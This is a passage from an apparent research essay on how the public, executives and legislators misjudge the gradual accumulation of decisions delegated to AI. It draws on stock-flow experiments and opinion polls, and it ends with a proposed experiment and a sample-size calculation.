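In the shop and bathtub tasks, the amount inside must change by exactly what enters minus what leaves, so the experimenters could mark an answer as wrong. An organisation could keep a register of decisions delegated to AI, and its total would follow the same rule by definition, but no physical law ensures that the register matches what people do. If staff had started checking the AI's work again without telling anyone, for example, delegation could fall even while the register showed more decisions being handed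 to the AI than taken back. Someone who predicted that fall might therefore be right.

Counting also treats every kind of decision as equal. The 100 kinds of decision that the invented organisation handed over in its first year might have been ways of sorting email, and the 20 in its fifth year might have included who gets a loan. Its delegation would then have been speeding up in the sense that matters to most people. Weighting the decisions by importance would help, but people would disagree about the weights, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring water in litres.

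The stocks also differ greatly in how long they last. Much of the carbon dioxide in the air stays there for centuries, but Utah can return acne prescriptions to doctors within a day. Waiting to see what happens is much more reasonable when delegation can be reversed that quickly than when a profession has stopped training people. An overall figure for AI delegation would combine both kinds.

Finally, surveys of use do not measure dependence. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) separates what a person can do, how far they depend on AI and how much work they hand over. These can change independently. A translator who uses AI every day but could manage without it depends on it less than an office that uses it once a month for a report nobody there can write unaided any more. To measure dependence, researchers have to take the AI away and see how well people work, as Pedersen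 and colleagues did with 13 doctors.

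## How the public and decision-makers see AI delegation

If people make the same errors about AI delegation as they do in the laboratory, they are likely to mistake slower growth for decline and expect to undo any harm quickly. Once they act, they are likely to add new rules before the old ones take effect, and to blame outside events for the results. Polls give only indirect evidence on this, because pollsters mostly ask people whether AI worries them and seldom ask how they think its role builds up.

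### What the experiments predict

People who rely on the correlation heuristic would mistake a drop in new handovers to AI for a drop in total delegation. About 15 to 30 per cent of MIT students made this kind of mistake on the shop problems. If these results carry over, a similar share of well-educated readers would look at a graph of slowing handovers and conclude that delegation had peaked. Few would make the mistake while adoption was accelerating, because new handovers and total delegation would both be rising.

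The error also depends on which figures people see. Gallup publishes the share of employees who use AI, which is a stock, so readers can see that the share is still rising. A report that companies signed fewer new AI contracts this year than last gives only an inflow, so readers have to work out how the number of contracts in force changed.

Waiting for clear harm would seem safer than it is. Suppose AI takes over r more kinds of decision each year, harm takes D years to become obvious, and a remedy takes another R years to stop the growth. Between the start of the harm and the end of the growth, the total rises by

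r × (D + R)

If people delegate 20 more kinds of decision each year, and take two years to notice the harm and three to stop the growth, the total number delegated rises by 100. Someone who reasoned as many MIT students did about carbon dioxide would in effect set R to zero. That would be nearly right for Utah's acne prescriptions but badly wrong for a profession that has stopped training people.

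The beer game suggests that when people do act, they may overdo it. A hypothetical legislature, for example, wants to return 60 kinds of decision from AI to people. Its rules take effect three years after legislators pass them, and each year legislators pass enough to cover half the gap they think remains. The table shows how many kinds of decision each year's rules cover. The middle column uses the average weight Sterman's players gave to their supply line.

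| Year | Ignore pending rules | Count 34% of pending rules | Count all pending rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 24.9 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Eventual total | 105 | 83 | 60 |

Legislators who ignored pending rules would take 105 kinds of decision away from AI, including 45 they had been content to leave with it. Those who acted like the average beer game player would take away 83. Ignoring delays can therefore make the same people look complacent before they act and heavy-handed afterwards.

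Real legislatures might do better, since they pass few laws and argue about each one at length. Unlike Sterman's players, a legislator may also have good reason to discount what is still pending, because a court might strike down a rule or a later vote might weaken it.

The beer game players also blamed their customers for swings they had helped to cause. Something similar could happen with AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a loop in which organisations that use algorithms produce ideas, documents and decisions faster, which raises the pace that others expect, so others adopt more algorithms to keep up. Every manager in the loop sees the pressure as coming from outside. That is nearly true for a single small firm, as it was in Sterman's investment example, but false for an industry as a whole and for a government that sets the industry's rules.

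Hiring could work the same way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use the firm's AI model, Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. If many firms hire fewer beginners now, all of them may struggle to find experienced staff in several years. Managers might then blame schools or the job market for the shortage and treat it as a reason to delegate more work to AI. So far, the interviews support only the fall in hiring.

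### Public worry about AI

Most Americans worry about AI now, which they would have little reason to do if they expected to be able to reverse any harm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) chose "too quickly". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

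Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. All five found more negative views of AI than positive, though the size of the gap varied with the question. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in its headline figures, and found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent more good than harm. Pew did offer one, and 37 per cent chose it. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

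These figures are strong evidence against the idea that people ignore AI because it is arriving gradually, but much weaker evidence that people understand how delegation accumulates.

"Too fast" is a judgement about a rate. One person may give that answer because she fears how much AI will eventually control. Another may find the pace of change tiring, and would relax as soon as it slowed, even though the total was still rising. The poll counts them together. A pollster could tell them apart by asking what would happen to the amount of work AI does if organisations handed over less new work next year than this year.

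Climate research gives a reason to treat worry about a problem as separate from understanding it. In the Australian experiments, people who wanted to act now on climate change did no better on the accumulation task than those who preferred to wait.

The trend in worry is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people are tracking a total. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

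| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Concern has barely moved since, even though daily use of AI at work doubled between the second quarter of 2025 and August 2026. But people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 could not report greater concern on this scale. On a different question, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 in a year, after two years of improving attitudes, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

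Questions about gradual losses are more relevant to delegation. Nearly eight in ten respondents in the same poll expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* reports that more than half of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025 feared for their independent thinking. People can evidently imagine AI doing harm without a sudden disaster.

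That still doesn't show that they reason about accumulation. In Elon University's *Poll: Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities*, adults expected AI to do more harm than good over ten years to each of the 12 human capacities they were asked about. Such a uniform result could reflect considered views about each capacity, but it could equally come from a general distrust of AI. Similarly, general sympathy with environmental causes seemed to explain many of the answers Dryden and colleagues received about the climate.

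Worried people also go on using AI. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future. A comparison between countries can't show that the users themselves are worried, but interviews suggest that some are. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the same person often expressed both hope and alarm. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by using AI to review contracts also asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The lawyer kept delegating after noticing this possible gradual loss, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the choice.

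### Executives and AI staff

Business executives make many of the decisions that increase delegation to AI, and most report little effect so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

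These executives expected a change they had not yet seen, so they were not simply extending the past. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found a gap between AI's effects on productivity and what the accounts show, which they think is probably because revenue arrives late. So at least some executives may be allowing for delay. Or they may believe the benefits are still coming because that is a comfortable thing to believe about an investment that has not paid off, and a survey of expectations can't rule that out.

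Employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent, while executives expected a fall. The two groups may disagree partly because they watch different flows of staff. A firm with 1,000 staff, of whom 100 leave each year, must hire 300 people in three years to stay the same size. If it hires 293, it shrinks by 0.7 per cent without dismissing anybody. The executive who sets the hiring budget knows this, but an employee who watches for layoffs sees nothing unusual. The survey didn't test this explanation, and employees may just be more hopeful.

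Staff at the AI developer Anthropic expect much faster change than the American public does. In August 2026 the company put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

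The public and the staff had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI and not in their theory of the labour market. When the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median answer implied growth in 2030 of 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for the staff.

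Neither group had to work out a stock from its flows, so the survey can't show whether AI staff understand accumulation any better. It asked what AI would be able to do, so it doesn't show how much people would delegate to it. The staff also chose to work at an AI company, and many would profit from rapid progress, so their forecasts may reflect belief in the product as well as knowledge of it.

#### Whether expertise protects

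In the laboratory, engineers, executives and logistics professionals made the usual errors despite their expertise. The exceptions were people who had practised a very similar problem, such as the German business students on the factory task.

By that standard, a machine learning engineer is an expert in what models can do but may be a beginner at judging how reliance on them builds up. A hospital manager who plans training places years ahead might be better at it while knowing little about AI. Confidence isn't a reliable sign of this skill either. A Wiblin interview with Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, describes a "night and day" gap between an apprehensive public and optimistic AI experts, but optimism about outcomes doesn't show whether someone could work out in which minute a shop held the most people.

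Decision-makers can also misjudge the inflow itself. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), based on interviews in several professions, found that some adoption decisions may rest on faulty beliefs about what the tools can do. Participants said they became more positive about AI as they used it more. This could be because they had learned its strengths or because they had not yet encountered its rare errors.

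Measuring the total work AI agents do may help more than expertise, since nobody then has to infer it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, counted the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company and found that by August the agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They also estimated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Over the same period the company hired for a smaller share of junior technical posts, so a firm can measure how much its agents do and still reduce the number of people learning to do the work themselves.

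None of these surveys covers legislators or government officials, whose errors would most affect how rules accumulate. Executives are a poor substitute because ministers answer to voters, can't easily reverse a law, and rarely see its results before leaving office.

### Other reasons for inaction

A government might do little about a kind of delegation that many people fear because decision-makers misunderstand accumulation, but decision-makers who fully understand it could also hold back.

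Apart from misjudged accumulation, competition is perhaps the most obvious reason leaders don't slow AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Donald Trump has resisted one because China might gain an advantage. A company or country that slows down alone falls behind, and it may not reduce the total amount of development if a rival takes its place. Teaching its leaders how accumulation works would not change that, but an agreement that also bound their rivals might. If leaders still refused to slow down under such an agreement, competition would be a less convincing explanation.

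People may also benefit personally from delegation that harms their organisation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a worker who can either put effort into a task or hand it to an AI system that makes more mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra mistakes cost the firm $10 and the effort saved is worth $15 to the worker. A worker who weighs the two equally will delegate, leaving the firm $10 worse off. Even though each worker can see exactly what is happening, the firm's losses grow because the workers who cause them don't bear the full cost.

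Uncertainty can justify waiting as well, provided that mistakes are cheap to undo. Say a restriction costs 10 units, and there is a one in four chance that delegation will prove harmful. If people can reverse it quickly, with only 5 units of harm before they do, waiting has an expected cost of

0.25 × (5 + 10) = 3.75

which is much less than the 10 units it costs to restrict delegation at once. If the harm is permanent and costs 60 units, waiting has an expected cost of 0.25 × 60 = 15, and acting early is cheaper. Someone who prefers to wait in the reversible case is therefore reasoning well. The laboratory error would be to treat the permanent case as though it were reversible, so a survey that asks about "AI" in general can't tell good judgement from bad.

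Or people may have decided that delegation is worth it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes the use of AI assistance as often a calculated trade-off between the quality of the result and the feeling of control. A patient might gladly give up some control for a faster diagnosis. In Anthropic's large survey, 48 per cent of Americans named curing diseases such as cancer among their three biggest hopes for AI, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found hope alongside growing worry. But people can only weigh that trade-off well if they know what they are giving up. A lawyer who saves an hour on each contract notices the benefit immediately, while any loss of skill would come too slowly to notice from day to day.

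Low trust in politicians probably matters too. In Labow's figures, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Voters who want human control but don't believe politicians would provide it may not press for new laws, however well they understand stocks and flows.

These explanations can all be true at once. Competition may push a firm to delegate, private convenience may speed this up, and everyone may believe they can stop later because they misjudge delay. The surveys don't measure how much this misjudgment contributes.

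### An experiment on accumulation and AI

No published experiment appears to have put a stock-flow task in an AI setting. The closest studies cover related subjects. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had people read texts about AI and then answer questions about loss of control and who is responsible when AI causes harm. A direct test would be fairly cheap and could avoid several weaknesses of the earlier studies.

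The basic task could reuse the shop graph. Half the participants would see lines for people entering and leaving a shop each minute, and the other half would see the same lines labelled as the kinds of decision a city council hands to AI and takes back each month. Both groups would answer the usual four questions, which 90 students in India were recently asked in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* The lines must show decisions entering and leaving a register, because the medical students did badly on stories where the lines showed influences on a stock. Participants should also get the starting total, so that nobody answers "can't be determined" just because it is missing.

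A second random split would test whether people know the principle but don't think to use it. Half would get the indirect question, which asks in which month the council had delegated the most. The other half would get a direct question, for example asking how the number of decisions taken back must compare with the number handed over for the total to stop growing. Earlier studies changed the wording and the answer format together, so here everyone would answer in words to isolate the effect of the wording.

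Another version could test a remedy by asking participants to forecast the council's total for a few months ahead before they answer. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, asking people to forecast before they decided removed their errors, while asking them only to read values off the graph gave no clear advantage.

Researchers could then study supply lines by having participants play the legislature from the earlier example, with pending rules displayed on the screen, and estimating how much weight participants gave those rules. Afterwards, participants would rank the causes of any overshoot, much as people in the study of anthropomorphic language ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Adding "my own earlier decisions" to the list would show whether participants recognised the feedback.

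#### Measuring policy views

Participants would also say, before and after the task, whether they favoured waiting, cheap precautions or costly action on delegation. They should answer separately for delegation that people can reverse in a day and delegation that takes years to reverse, because waiting is sensible in the first case. The sample has to contain real disagreement. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, nobody chose "wait and see" on climate change beforehand, so the study couldn't test whether people who misunderstood accumulation were more likely to choose it. Disagreement should be easier to find on AI, since 27 per cent of Americans think the pace is about right.

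Even a strong correlation between scores and policy views wouldn't show that one causes the other. The researchers would therefore teach accumulation to a random half of the participants and give the rest a lesson of equal length on how language models work. Neither lesson should contain anything frightening, such as the story about contaminated water in the bathtub text used in Australia. If the accumulation lesson raised scores but didn't change policy views, misperception would probably explain little of the inaction. If it made people more cautious about slow, lasting forms of delegation but not about reversible ones, that would be good evidence that misperception matters.

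Any effect on policy views may be small. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes an experiment in which correcting people's beliefs about how many others support climate action hardly changed their own support. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula gives the number of people needed in each:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

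Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who favour action in the two groups, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Each group needs about 384 people to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and about 1,560 to detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent.

An online panel can supply enough members of the public, but officials are much harder to recruit. With 100 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more between the policy views of officials and the public. If all 200 participants did the same delegation task, the study could still estimate how often they made the basic error to within about 7 percentage points.
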